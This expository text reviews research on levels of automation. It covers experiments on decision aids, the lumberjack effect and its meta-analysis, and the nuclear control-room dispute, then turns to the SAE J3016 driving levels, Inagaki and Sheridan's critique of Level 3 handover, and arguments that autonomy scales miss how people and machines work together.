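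Officers and engineers also use less formal terms. A person is "in the loop" if the machine must wait for their decision, "on the loop" if they supervise and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if the machine acts without supervision. Psychologists use "out of the loop" to describe a loss of awareness and skill rather than an arrangement of authority. An operator with 15 seconds to veto a Patriot launch may therefore be out of the loop in the psychological sense while still being on the loop in the military sense.

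## Testing the stages-and-levels model, 2001 to the present

The Pentagon's categories cover whether an operator can stop a weapon, but not how often operators notice that they should. Psychologists found a new way to study how often operators notice in the four-stage model of 2000. They compared machines that report on a situation with machines that recommend an action, and made both give wrong answers some of the time.

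### Two displays for pilots facing ice

Aircraft icing is a demanding test because the right response depends on where the ice is, and the wrong response will make the problem worse. If ice makes the wings stall, the pilot has to lower the nose and add power. If it makes the tailplane (the small wing at the back) stall, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps.

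Around 2000, a team of engineers and psychologists was developing a "smart icing system" for aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe how it would measure the effect of ice on the aircraft's performance and control during flight, using the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. Such a system has to infer icing from indirect signs, so it will sometimes be wrong.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two ways for a decision aid to present its conclusions. A status display described the icing problem, and a command display told the pilot how to deal with it. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had neither. The experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with that kind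 of icing, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

Both displays helped the pilots when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those who had no aid, especially with the command display. A likely reason is that the command display lets a pilot act without considering where the ice is, while a pilot with a status display still has to work out the response and may notice that the aircraft's behavior does not match the display.

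The status display automates the second stage, analysing information, and the command display adds the third, choosing an action. The command display is at level 4 of the ten-level scale, the level Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had set as the maximum for risky decisions in air traffic control. The icing result suggests that this maximum is too high when the advice may be wrong and the person has little time to check it. The evidence comes from only nine pilots per display and one kind of emergency.

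### Choosing targets with an unreliable aid

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people had to decide quickly which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One aid only supplied information. Three others supported the decision itself, ranging from a list of options to a single recommendation. The aids were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

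Participants made decisions faster with reliable automation of any kind than by hand. When an aid that was usually right made a mistake, accuracy fell more with any of the three forms of decision support than with the information aid. The stage of automation therefore mattered even when the level of decision support was low. When the less reliable aids made mistakes, accuracy fell with both information and decision support.

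Complacency seems to explain the greater harm with the more reliable decision aids, since people have good reason to follow advice that is right four times in five. The result at 60 per cent also limits the case for information aids, since someone who reasons carefully from false information will still choose the wrong target.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compares manual control, partial automation and full automation in a simulated combat flight. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking errors were highest under manual control. But people responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, which suggests that keeping the final decision also kept them more attentive. This supports leaving weapon release to the pilot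 for performance reasons, apart from any legal or moral ones.

### The lumberjack effect as a testable claim

Wickens generalised such results into the lumberjack effect, named after a saying that Wickens used as a subtitle: "The higher the tree, the harder it falls." Wickens argues in *The lumberjack analogy of automation dependence* that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload more while the machine works, but makes the human response worse when the machine fails.

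Both parts concern the person and the machine together, and an experiment could contradict either one by finding that routine performance doesn't improve as the degree of automation rises, or that recovery doesn't get worse. The usual explanation for the second part is that people lose situation awareness as the machine does more. This explanation can be tested separately, because people might recover badly for another reason, such as lack of practice.

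If the claim is true, the best degree of automation depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose a designer is choosing between two systems, and the more automated one saves g seconds on each routine case but costs c extra seconds on each failure. If a fraction p of cases are failures, the more automated system saves time on average when

(1 − p) × g > p × c, or equivalently p < g ÷ (g + c).

If the more automated system saves 2 seconds when it works and loses 38 when it fails, the break-even failure rate is 2 ÷ 40, or 5 per cent. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the system saves an average of 1.6 seconds per case, and at 10 per cent it loses an average of 2 seconds. In an aircraft or a power station, a failure may kill people, so even a very low failure rate can outweigh the time saved.

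### Pooling eighteen experiments

By the early 2010s, some experiments had found the trade-off, while others had found no disadvantage when the automation failed. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, which combined earlier studies statistically. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as a test based on 18 studies.

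The team searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. A study qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. The team then ranked the systems within each study by degree of automation, using rules that covered every pair of systems compared.

Few of the original articles reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the results too. If people did significantly better with one system than another, the first got a higher rank, and otherwise the two tied. The team used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Each pair of systems in a study counts in favour if the more automated system ranks higher on results and against if it ranks lower. Tau is 1 if every pair counts in favour and −1 if every pair counts against.

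Suppose a study compares manual control with a low and a high degree of automation. People do significantly better with the high degree than with the other two, which do not differ from each other. In two of the three pairs, performance is better with more automation, and the third pair is a tie. The version of the formula that allows for ties gives 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

| Measure | Studies | Average tau | As automation increased |
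|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | People and machine together did better |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | 0.29 | People had more attention to spare |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | People found the work easier |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | People recovered less well |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | People were less aware |

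The improvement in routine performance is the best supported of these results. Twelve of the 16 studies found that routine performance improved with more automation, three found no relation, and one found that it got worse. The ranking included manual control where a study had tested it, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation rather than from having more of it.

The drawbacks are less certain. Of the nine studies of recovery, five found that it got worse, three found practically no relation, and one found a relation in the opposite direction. Of the eleven studies of awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect, and two found a gain. The team also tested only for effects in the predicted direction. Testing for effects in either direction would have doubled the probability of getting such averages by chance, to about 6 per cent for recovery and 10 per cent for awareness,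 both above the usual limit of 5 per cent.

The method loses information in other ways. Each average gives every study the same weight, regardless of its number of participants. Large and small differences count equally if they are statistically significant, and a real difference counts as a tie if the study was too small to detect it. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that their coding was coarse and might have understated the trends.

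### From analysing information to choosing an action

In the meta-analysis, the team also looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. In six of the studies, including the icing and targeting experiments, the less automated system only gathered or analysed information, while the more automated one helped to choose an action. Among these six, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual recovery, compared with 0.51 and −0.34 among all the studies.

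The team concluded that a critical boundary lies between the second and third stages. Their explanation draws on the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember things better when they produce them than when they only read them. By the same reasoning, an operator who chooses each action will understand the situation better when the automation stops.

The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six studies had measured how people recovered after a complete breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey had worked on both. The evidence for a sharp drop in performance at the boundary therefore comes from those two experiments, and it was found in a search for patterns after the main analysis.

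The icing and targeting experiments are not evidence for the −0.90 itself, because their aids gave wrong information instead of breaking down. Their results still go in the same direction and support the boundary for a different kind of failure. With them, the evidence that decision support carries an extra risk is stronger than the meta-analysis alone would suggest, but nobody has measured the size of that risk well.

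The team also used its results to question the advice that medium degrees of automation are best. It argued that each increase in automation adds some risk, so no degree has benefits without drawbacks. But Kendall's tau detects only a steady rise or fall, so a meta-analysis based on it can miss the pattern that supporters of intermediate levels expect. For example, if people recover best at a middle degree and equally badly at a low and a high one, recovery improves between low and middle, worsens between middle and high, and is tied between low and high, so tau is zero.

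### Professional operators

Students were the participants in all but four of the 18 studies. The meta-analysis found no sign that this affected the trade-off, but four studies are too few to be sure. Jamieson and Skraaning examined those four in 2018 and found little evidence of the lumberjack effect. A dash means that the study contributed no result for that measure.

| Participants and task | Routine performance | Recovery by hand | Workload | Awareness |
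|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel planning routes for unmanned aircraft | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel scheduling several unmanned aircraft | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers detecting conflicts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in the icing experiment | 1 | – | – | – |

On this evidence, Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the hypothesis might work for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but not for complex work. They were right to object to applying the result more widely, but the table cannot show that the effect is absent. The first study had six participants and the second had three at each level of automation, so a zero may only mean that the study was too small. The icing experiment, the one with a full simulator and airline pilots, did find that wrong advice was especially harmful when given as a command. The ranking for routine performance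 leaves out this harm.

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at the Halden reactor project in Norway, then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They tested licensed crews in a simulator that reproduced a whole nuclear control room. The crews carried out operating procedures using a computerised system with a manual setting and three settings at which the computer did more of the work.

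Eight crews worked at all four settings. In each scenario they first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure-relief valves. One valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not go on to the next step. Then there was a separate disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical fault, and the reactor shut down automatically. Both events made the stuck valve a problem again, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve in the same line before too much coolant escaped.

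Crews handled the failure about equally well at every setting, and their workload did not differ. Their measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

### Whether the nuclear study was a proper test

Wickens and colleagues replied that it was not, and gave five reasons. The first was that the failure was in a valve, which belonged to the plant, and not in the procedure system, whose degree of automation the experimenters varied. The procedure system kept working and gave no wrong advice. An aid that still works during an emergency may well help people deal with it, and may help more if it is more automated.

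This objection identifies the kind of failure correctly but defines automation failure too narrowly. Wickens had elsewhere listed a stuck hydraulic valve as an example of automation failure, along with software errors and machines that behave in ways the user does not expect. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that overly narrow and overly broad definitions both weaken models of human performance. They use aviation accidents and incidents to show what narrow definitions miss.

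Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 after a faulty altimeter reading caused the automatic throttle to cut engine power during the approach, as it was designed to do just before landing. The throttle was in working order, but the crew still had to recover from what it did. The nuclear scenario is a milder case of the same kind, since a fault elsewhere stopped the procedure system from doing its job. The scenario is therefore relevant to failures in which the automation halts at a visible problem, but has little relevance to those in which it misleads people.

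The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Ratings collected at the end also cannot show what the operators understood when the valve first stuck. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that operators had the valve problem constantly in mind because it recurred throughout the scenario, and that the meta-analysis also used indirect signs of awareness, such as errors. The second point is a fair criticism of the meta-analysis, but importance ratings still do not measure what operators knew at the time. The apparent rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

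The critics also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which gave them an estimated 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They again found no significant difference in response time or task performance. This answers most of the objection for large effects, but they could still have missed a small one.

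Another complaint was that the study did not measure routine performance and so could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore could not test the first part of the lumberjack claim. But the second part predicts worse performance during failures regardless of routine performance, so a study of failures alone can contradict it.

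The operators' ratings support the critics. At higher degrees of automation, crews reported poorer cooperation with the system and felt more out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because the questions addressed the hypothesis most directly. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation might explain them. Experienced operators may sense a risk that doesn't appear in a few test scenarios, so the ratings are a reason to keep testing, although they don't show that anyone performed worse.

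Even allowing for these points, the nuclear study shows that more automation does not always make professional crews perform worse when something goes wrong. It counts heavily against the lumberjack effect if the hypothesis is that more automation worsens recovery in every kind of work, but it is only one exception, for one kind of failure, if the hypothesis describes a tendency. Wickens and colleagues conceded that it is still an open question whether the effect applies to complex systems in real workplaces.

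### A larger experiment on taking over

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. Half used automation that highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass at a safe distance, so the students had to judge which were in conflict and resolve those by changing an aircraft's height. The other half used automation that detected conflicts and resolved them by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

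Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in all. The automation missed the same six conflicts for both groups, and the students using the highlighting resolved those six faster. The experiment compared automation on either side of the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action, and it used far more people than most earlier experiments.

The cause is harder to identify, because students with the highlighting had to resolve all 30 conflicts themselves, while the others had to resolve only the six that the automation missed. The first group therefore had both more practice and more reason to watch the aircraft. The distinction may not matter much to a designer, since real automation also takes away both practice and involvement, but it matters when choosing a remedy, because regular training could restore the practice but not the involvement.

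Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement. Griffiths and colleagues wanted to know whether these ratings could be used to predict when someone was about to respond badly, so that a system could adjust in time. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more when their trust was above it. In the group's previous experiment, participants had responded more slowly as their trust rose, and workload had made no difference. Such ratings are not yet reliable enough to guide changes in the degree of automation during a task.

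Research on driving helps explain why automation can improve or worsen situation awareness. Automation frees attention, which people may give to the task or to something else. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of many driving experiments, found that drivers who did other things had poorer situation awareness with automation than when driving manually. Findings on workload are also inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found workload about the same with partial automation as in manual driving, while others found it at an unsuitable level.

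### Which intermediate levels have support

Among intermediate arrangements, the evidence best supports having the machine gather and analyse information while the person chooses what to do. This arrangement did better than decision support in the icing and targeting experiments when the aid was wrong, and better than automatic resolution when the automation missed aircraft conflicts. All these tasks require a series of quick judgments and let people see some of the underlying evidence. In the targeting task, the advantage shrank or disappeared when the aid was wrong 40 per cent of the time.

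A second arrangement, in which the machine recommends an action and the person decides, is riskier than its place in the middle of the scale suggests. Good advice helps, but when the advice is wrong, people may do worse than they would have alone, even though they are free to ignore it. The danger is greatest when the advice is usually right and there is little time to check it.

There is much less evidence on whether a machine should wait for approval or act unless somebody objects, which is the difference between levels 5 and 6. The second unmanned-aircraft study in the table is one of the few that address this question. Operators tended to do worse when the machine acted unless they vetoed it, but with three people at each level, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

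Some evidence also supports leaving people to carry out part of the action, mainly how students recovered in the 1999 target experiment. But the students had a continuous task, while the nuclear crews were following a written procedure. Doing more of that procedure by hand gave the crews no measurable advantage when the valve stuck.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's concern about fading skills. Rare failures are almost as hard to study, because each participant can be truly surprised only once. An experiment that compared three degrees of automation with 30 people at each would need 90 participants to get 90 such responses. With licensed nuclear operators working in crews of three, 90 independent results would require 90 crews, or 270 people.

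## The driving automation levels, 2012 to the present

A driver with an ordinary licence may have to take over from a machine at 120 km/h after ten minutes of looking at something else, whereas nuclear operators train for years before anyone relies on them to take over. Whether the driver may look away is both a legal and a psychological question, and the levels that carmakers now use began in a legal study.

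### From German law to SAE

In 2012 a project group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) set out five levels of vehicle automation. The group wanted to know how each level would fit German law, so it ranked the driver's duties. An English version of its report, *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, is dated July 2013.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own five levels in May 2013, as guidance for states considering laws on self-driving cars. An SAE task force reviewed both sets and discussed them with both organisations. SAE then published a six-level scale, J3016, in January 2014. The NHTSA levels match the other two sets only roughly.

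| BASt level | Division of work | NHTSA, 2013 | SAE, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | The driver steers and controls speed | 0, no automation | 0, no automation |
| Assisted | The system does one of the two, and the driver does the other and watches the road | 1, function-specific automation | 1, driver assistance |
| Partially automated | The system does both, and the driver watches constantly | 2, combined function automation | 2, partial automation |
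| Highly automated | The driver may stop watching but must take over when the system asks | 3, limited self-driving automation | 3, conditional automation |
| Fully automated | The system asks the driver to take over at its limits, and makes the car safe itself if the driver does not | 3 or 4, depending on whether it can drive a whole trip | 4, high automation |
| None | The system drives wherever a person could | 4, full self-driving automation | 5, full automation |

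According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the second edition of J3016, the task force "largely adopted the BASt levels". It added a sixth level, changed the names and defined the supporting terms. The new names can confuse anyone comparing older research, because a "highly automated" car in the BASt report is at SAE's Level 3, while "high automation" is SAE's Level 4.

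The task force found NHTSA's levels too loosely worded for a technical standard. The levels also applied to whole vehicles and counted devices such as anti-lock brakes, which act only momentarily in an emergency. SAE left such devices out because they don't change the driver's job. The US government later switched to SAE's six levels, which the Department of Transportation uses in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

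SAE has revised J3016 three times. The 2014 edition defined only the top three levels in detail, as In Compliance Magazine's *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report* shows. The 2016 edition kept the levels but distinguished the bottom three more clearly. The 2018 edition corrected a few errors and added terms. SAE wrote the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the main change was a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4, according to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021). That magazine, which SAE publishes, calls the classification "perpetually controversial".

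ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which matches SAE's text, is still the published edition. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project begun in August 2023 to produce a successor.

### The terms behind the levels

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides it into six parts:

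1. steering;
2. accelerating and braking;
3. monitoring the road, which means detecting and recognising objects and events and preparing to respond;
4. carrying out the response;
5. planning manoeuvres, such as overtaking;
6. making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures.

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. SAE used this division to set the boundary of the dynamic driving task, which includes tactical and operational effort but excludes strategic decisions about whether, when and where to travel.

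Fallback is the response when a system can no longer perform the driving task, either because something has broken or because the car is about to leave the conditions the system was designed for. A person may respond by driving on. Otherwise, the person or the system has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop such as parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

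These conditions make up the operational design domain. They can include road types, speeds, weather, times of day and city boundaries. The 2014 edition used the vaguer term "driving mode".

### Six levels from five questions

An engineer can find the level of a feature by answering five questions in order and stopping at the first "no":

1. Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is at Level 0.
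2. Does it do both at the same time? If not, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also monitor the road and respond to what happens there? If not, it is at Level 2.
4. Can it always perform the fallback itself? If not, it is at Level 3.
5. Can it drive wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive? If not, it is at Level 4. If it can, it is at Level 5.

| Level | Name since 2016 | Steering and speed | Monitoring and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
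|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
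| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Stopping at the first "no" keeps the scale short but discards some differences. If a feature monitored the whole road and controlled speed but left the steering to the driver, its level would not reflect the monitoring. SAE also acknowledges that it combined two separate matters, who does the driving and where, into one scale for simplicity. An accurate description therefore gives both the level and the operational design domain.

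The word "sustained" in the first question excludes both emergency braking and ordinary cruise control, so neither raises a car above Level 0. According to the 2016 edition, ordinary cruise control is excluded because it holds a set speed regardless of traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, is Level 1.

The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. On one trip, a driver might reverse out of a garage at Level 0, follow a lorry with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, and add automatic steering on the motorway at Level 2. In a traffic jam, a Level 3 feature could do all the driving. At the destination, the driver could get out and let a Level 4 feature park the car.

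No test can establish a feature's level, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what it tells users to do. An employee in a prototype robotaxi may watch the road all day, ready to grab the wheel, just as a customer does in an ordinary car with automatic steering. The prototype is still at Level 4 and the customer's car at Level 2, because the manufacturer intends only the robotaxi to drive without supervision. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat but is still, by definition, the user who is ready to take over.

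The scale therefore ranks duties. It does not rank whether people fulfil them, which is the question that Bainbridge and the later experimenters studied.

### The driving levels beside the older scales

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe who decides on a single action and who is told about it afterwards. The table below places SAE's levels on that scale and shows how little the two have in common. Its middle column covers only routine adjustments of steering and speed.

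| SAE level | Level on the 1978 scale | What the 1978 level leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The car may still brake by itself in an emergency, an action at 7 or above |
| 1 | 7 or above for steering or speed, 1 for the other | The driver has to supervise the system |
| 2 | 7 or above for both | The driver has to supervise, and can override the system at any moment |
| 3 | 7 or above for both | The driver may stop watching but has to respond to a request |
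| 4 | 7 or above for both | Nobody in the car has a driving duty |
| 5 | 7 or above for both | The system has no limited operational design domain |

SAE's Levels 2 to 5 all fall in the same part of the 1978 scale, even though the driver's duty goes from constant watching to none at all. At level 10 of the 1978 scale, the computer decides whether to do the job. SAE's Level 5 is different because the user still chooses the destination, which is outside the dynamic driving task.

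Unlike the 1978 scale, the SAE levels don't distinguish a system that asks for the driver's approval from one that informs the driver before acting. One car might propose a lane change and wait for the driver to agree. Another might announce the change and allow a few seconds to cancel it. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 of the 1978 scale, but both cars could be at SAE Level 2.

The mismatch with the four-stage model of 2000 matters more for safety. SAE excludes systems that only inform or warn, so a company could build a car that detected every hazard and told the driver in good time, and it would still be at Level 0. Yet the earlier experiments best supported this division of work, in which the machine informs and the person decides. Those results may not carry over to driving, which often leaves less time to choose than the experimental tasks did.

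Two parts of J3016 resemble earlier work. Endsley and Kaber made monitoring a separate role in the 1990s, and SAE uses monitoring to separate Level 2 from Level 3. The ALFUS group scored the difficulty of a robot's surroundings separately from its independence, much as SAE distinguishes the operational design domain from the division of duties.

The documents do not show that SAE borrowed from the 1978 report or the 2000 model. The reference lists of the 2016 and 2021 editions omit both, along with the ALFUS framework. SAE names as its sources the BASt report and, for the definition of driving, Michon's 1985 chapter. The older scales could still have influenced SAE indirectly, through the BASt report or committee members who knew them, but the shared phrase "levels of automation" is only weak evidence that they did.

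### When the driver ignores the request

Sheridan himself objected to treating the two kinds of level as one. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) complain that NHTSA and the 2014 edition of J3016 used the general phrase "levels of automation" for levels specific to driving. They then use the older scale, including Inagaki's level 6.5, to look for a fault in SAE's Level 3.

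The 2016 edition describes a Level 3 system that asks the driver to take over, keeps driving for at least several seconds, and disengages "an appropriate time" after the request. At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres a second. If the driver has fallen asleep, or looks up and cannot make sense of the traffic, nobody is driving once the system disengages.

Inagaki and Sheridan treat the handover as an action that a designer can automate at different levels. This gives three alternatives to what they call the baseline:

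| Design | What the system does | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Asks the driver to take over within a set time, then disengages | Nobody controls the car |
| Level 5 | Asks the driver to take over, and disengages only once the driver is driving | The system keeps control and tries to stop safely |
| Level 6 | Asks, but also lets the driver refuse; after a refusal, it tries to stop safely | Nobody controls the car |
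| Level 6.5 | Tells the driver to take over at once and disengages shortly afterwards | Nobody controls the car |

They compare the designs by expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Let *a* be the benefit when the driver takes over successfully, *b* the benefit when the system handles the fallback, and *c* the cost when nobody controls the car. If the driver takes over with probability *r* and, where the design allows it, refuses with probability *v*, then:

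- baseline = r × a − (1 − r) × c
- level 5 = r × a + (1 − r) × b
- level 6 = r × a + v × b − (1 − r − v) × c

Level 5 beats level 6 by (1 − r − v) × (b + c), and level 6 beats the baseline by v × (b + c). Level 6.5 comes last because fewer drivers respond in such a short time, and those who do drive worse.

Suppose that 90 drivers in 100 take over, 4 would refuse if they could, and 6 do nothing. If either kind of successful fallback counts as 1 and an uncontrolled car counts as −100, the average score per driver is −9.1 for the baseline, −5.06 for level 6 and 1 for level 5. The 6 drivers who do nothing account for most of the difference between the baseline and level 5.

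The ranking follows almost directly from one assumption that is hard to dispute, that a system which keeps trying to control the car is better than no control at all. The calculation also assumes that drivers respond equally often under all the designs except level 6.5. This is more doubtful, since people who know that the car will stop by itself may make less effort. But this would not improve the baseline's ranking, because with the numbers above, level 5 would still score 1 even if no driver ever responded. The calculation cannot show whether engineers can build a system that reliably stops a car safely after a fault.

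Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a car that brakes gently while it makes the request. The braking alerts the driver and gives them more time. In the level 5 design, however, the braking helps only if drivers handle emergencies better than the system does, because it works by getting more drivers to take over. Even trained pilots can handle a sudden handover badly. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot overcorrected, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

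Inagaki and Sheridan propose two alternative changes to the definitions. SAE could place the "high automation" of its 2014 edition between Levels 3 and 4. At that level the system alerts the driver several seconds in advance but makes the car safe if the driver fails to respond. Or it could redefine Level 3 so that the system performs the fallback whenever the driver does not. Either change would restore an arrangement that BASt had described as its top level. Inagaki and Sheridan also suggest a gradual handover, in which the driver and the system both act on the steering wheel for a while and each senses the other's force.

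Their claim that a level is missing is weaker than their criticism of the baseline. They argue that Level 4 cannot fill the gap because it does not require a driver who is ready to respond. But the 2016 edition allowed a Level 4 system to request that the user take over, and then perform the fallback itself if the user ignored the request. Under SAE's rules, a system that can always do this is at Level 4 and one that can do it only sometimes is at Level 3, so every system has a level. Level 3, though, includes both a car that leaves an unresponsive driver to crash and a car that nearly always stops itself, and a buyer cannot tell them apart by the number.

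The 2021 edition addresses the case but adopts neither repair. It explains that some Level 3 systems may perform the fallback in favourable circumstances, such as when the hard shoulder is empty. It also describes a "failure mitigation strategy", in which a car stops in its lane and switches on its hazard lights if the driver ignores a request to take over. This function is optional at Level 3, and SAE treats it as a vehicle function outside the scope of the levels.

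### Categories that look like a ladder

SAE International says the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name the levels without ranking them. According to SAE, they do not indicate merit, technical sophistication or the order in which companies should introduce the levels. SAE also rules out fractional levels, so there can be no driving equivalent of Inagaki's level 6.5.

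SAE does not treat its levels as the order in which driving systems will be introduced, because a higher level can require less advanced technology. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather needs far more advanced technology than these shuttles do.

SAE also calls the levels descriptive rather than normative, so they classify a feature without setting a standard for it. A system that sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback is at Level 3, not Level 4, but SAE says that is no reason to call it unsafe.

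SAE nevertheless goes too far in calling its levels "nominal", because they are ordered by how much of the driving the system does. Each level gives the system every duty it had at the level below and then adds a duty or removes a limit. Swapping the numbers of Levels 2 and 4 would therefore lose a good deal of information, whereas the numbers of nominal categories, such as bus routes, can be swapped without loss. SAE is right only that the order is not one of quality, difficulty or time.

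SAE's wording also encourages people to read the levels as a ladder. The names run from "partial" through "conditional" and "high" to "full". In the 2021 edition, SAE says it added distinctions that provide for "a step-wise progression through the levels", and explains that a Level 5 feature would not be "demoted" to Level 4 for failing on one road.

Level 5 may be the wrong goal for a robotaxi company, though readers naturally take it to be the next step after Level 4. In the headline of *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, an article for the technology site Engadget, Božović (2026) goes on to ask what it takes to be a Level 5. But a service could expand from one city to every city in the country, a change its passengers would notice, and still be at Level 4 if its cars could not drive in snow that a typical driver could manage.

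In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, who study technology and society, object to the levels themselves, arguing that they draw attention to what a vehicle can do alone and away from the surroundings and people it depends on. The objection is stronger against the level number alone than against the full SAE standard, which also asks people to state the operational design domain, but headlines and advertisements usually give only the number.

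SAE has since moved some way in their direction. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a tenth-anniversary review, describes how the standard grew from technical vocabulary to cover human roles, and then fleets and remote assistance centres. The 2021 edition names the remote assistant, who helps a driverless vehicle without driving it. This help does not change the vehicle's level, so a fleet with one assistant for every five cars and a fleet with one for every hundred can both be at Level 4, although the first depends on twenty times as many assistants per car.

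## The dispute over whether levels help designers, 2002 to 2020

A remote assistant can help a driverless car only if they can see the road well and send the car instructions. SAE's levels cover neither requirement, and most earlier scales have similar gaps. From 2002 onwards, several researchers argued that rewording the scales would not close these gaps, because a scale of who does what leaves out how people and machines work together.

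### Whether automation changes the rest of the job

Dekker and Woods objected that a scale that ranks machines only by their share of the work leaves out how automation changes the rest of a person's job. For example, an accountant whose software adds up the figures no longer notices an odd figure while adding, and has to learn to spot a formula that leaves out a row.

Woods extends the argument in a later paper with Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They point out that help meant to free a person's attention can also give that person more to keep track of. They cite a "law of stretched systems", by which organisations use any improvement to demand more or faster work. If the software halves the time each client takes, the firm may give the accountant twice as many clients, leaving the accountant as busy as before but less familiar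 with each client's affairs.

Parasuraman and colleagues had allowed for such changes in 2000 by telling designers to test automation's effects on people. Experiments that compare levels can also detect new routines, such as the queuing that seems to have distracted students from failures in the 1999 target experiment. But the experimenters worked out this explanation only after the experiment, and a designer could not have predicted the problem from the level's name, "Batch Processing". The objection is therefore much stronger against designers who choose a level from a table without testing it than against those who use levels to plan tests.

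### Whether autonomy is one thing

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that "autonomy" has two meanings. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage by itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. These are close to capability and authority, and the problems a mismatch causes depend on which is greater.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people let the machine do things it cannot do well | The machine can do the work, but people may not understand what it is doing |
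| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do or direct most of the work | Under-reliance: people stop the machine from doing things it can do well |

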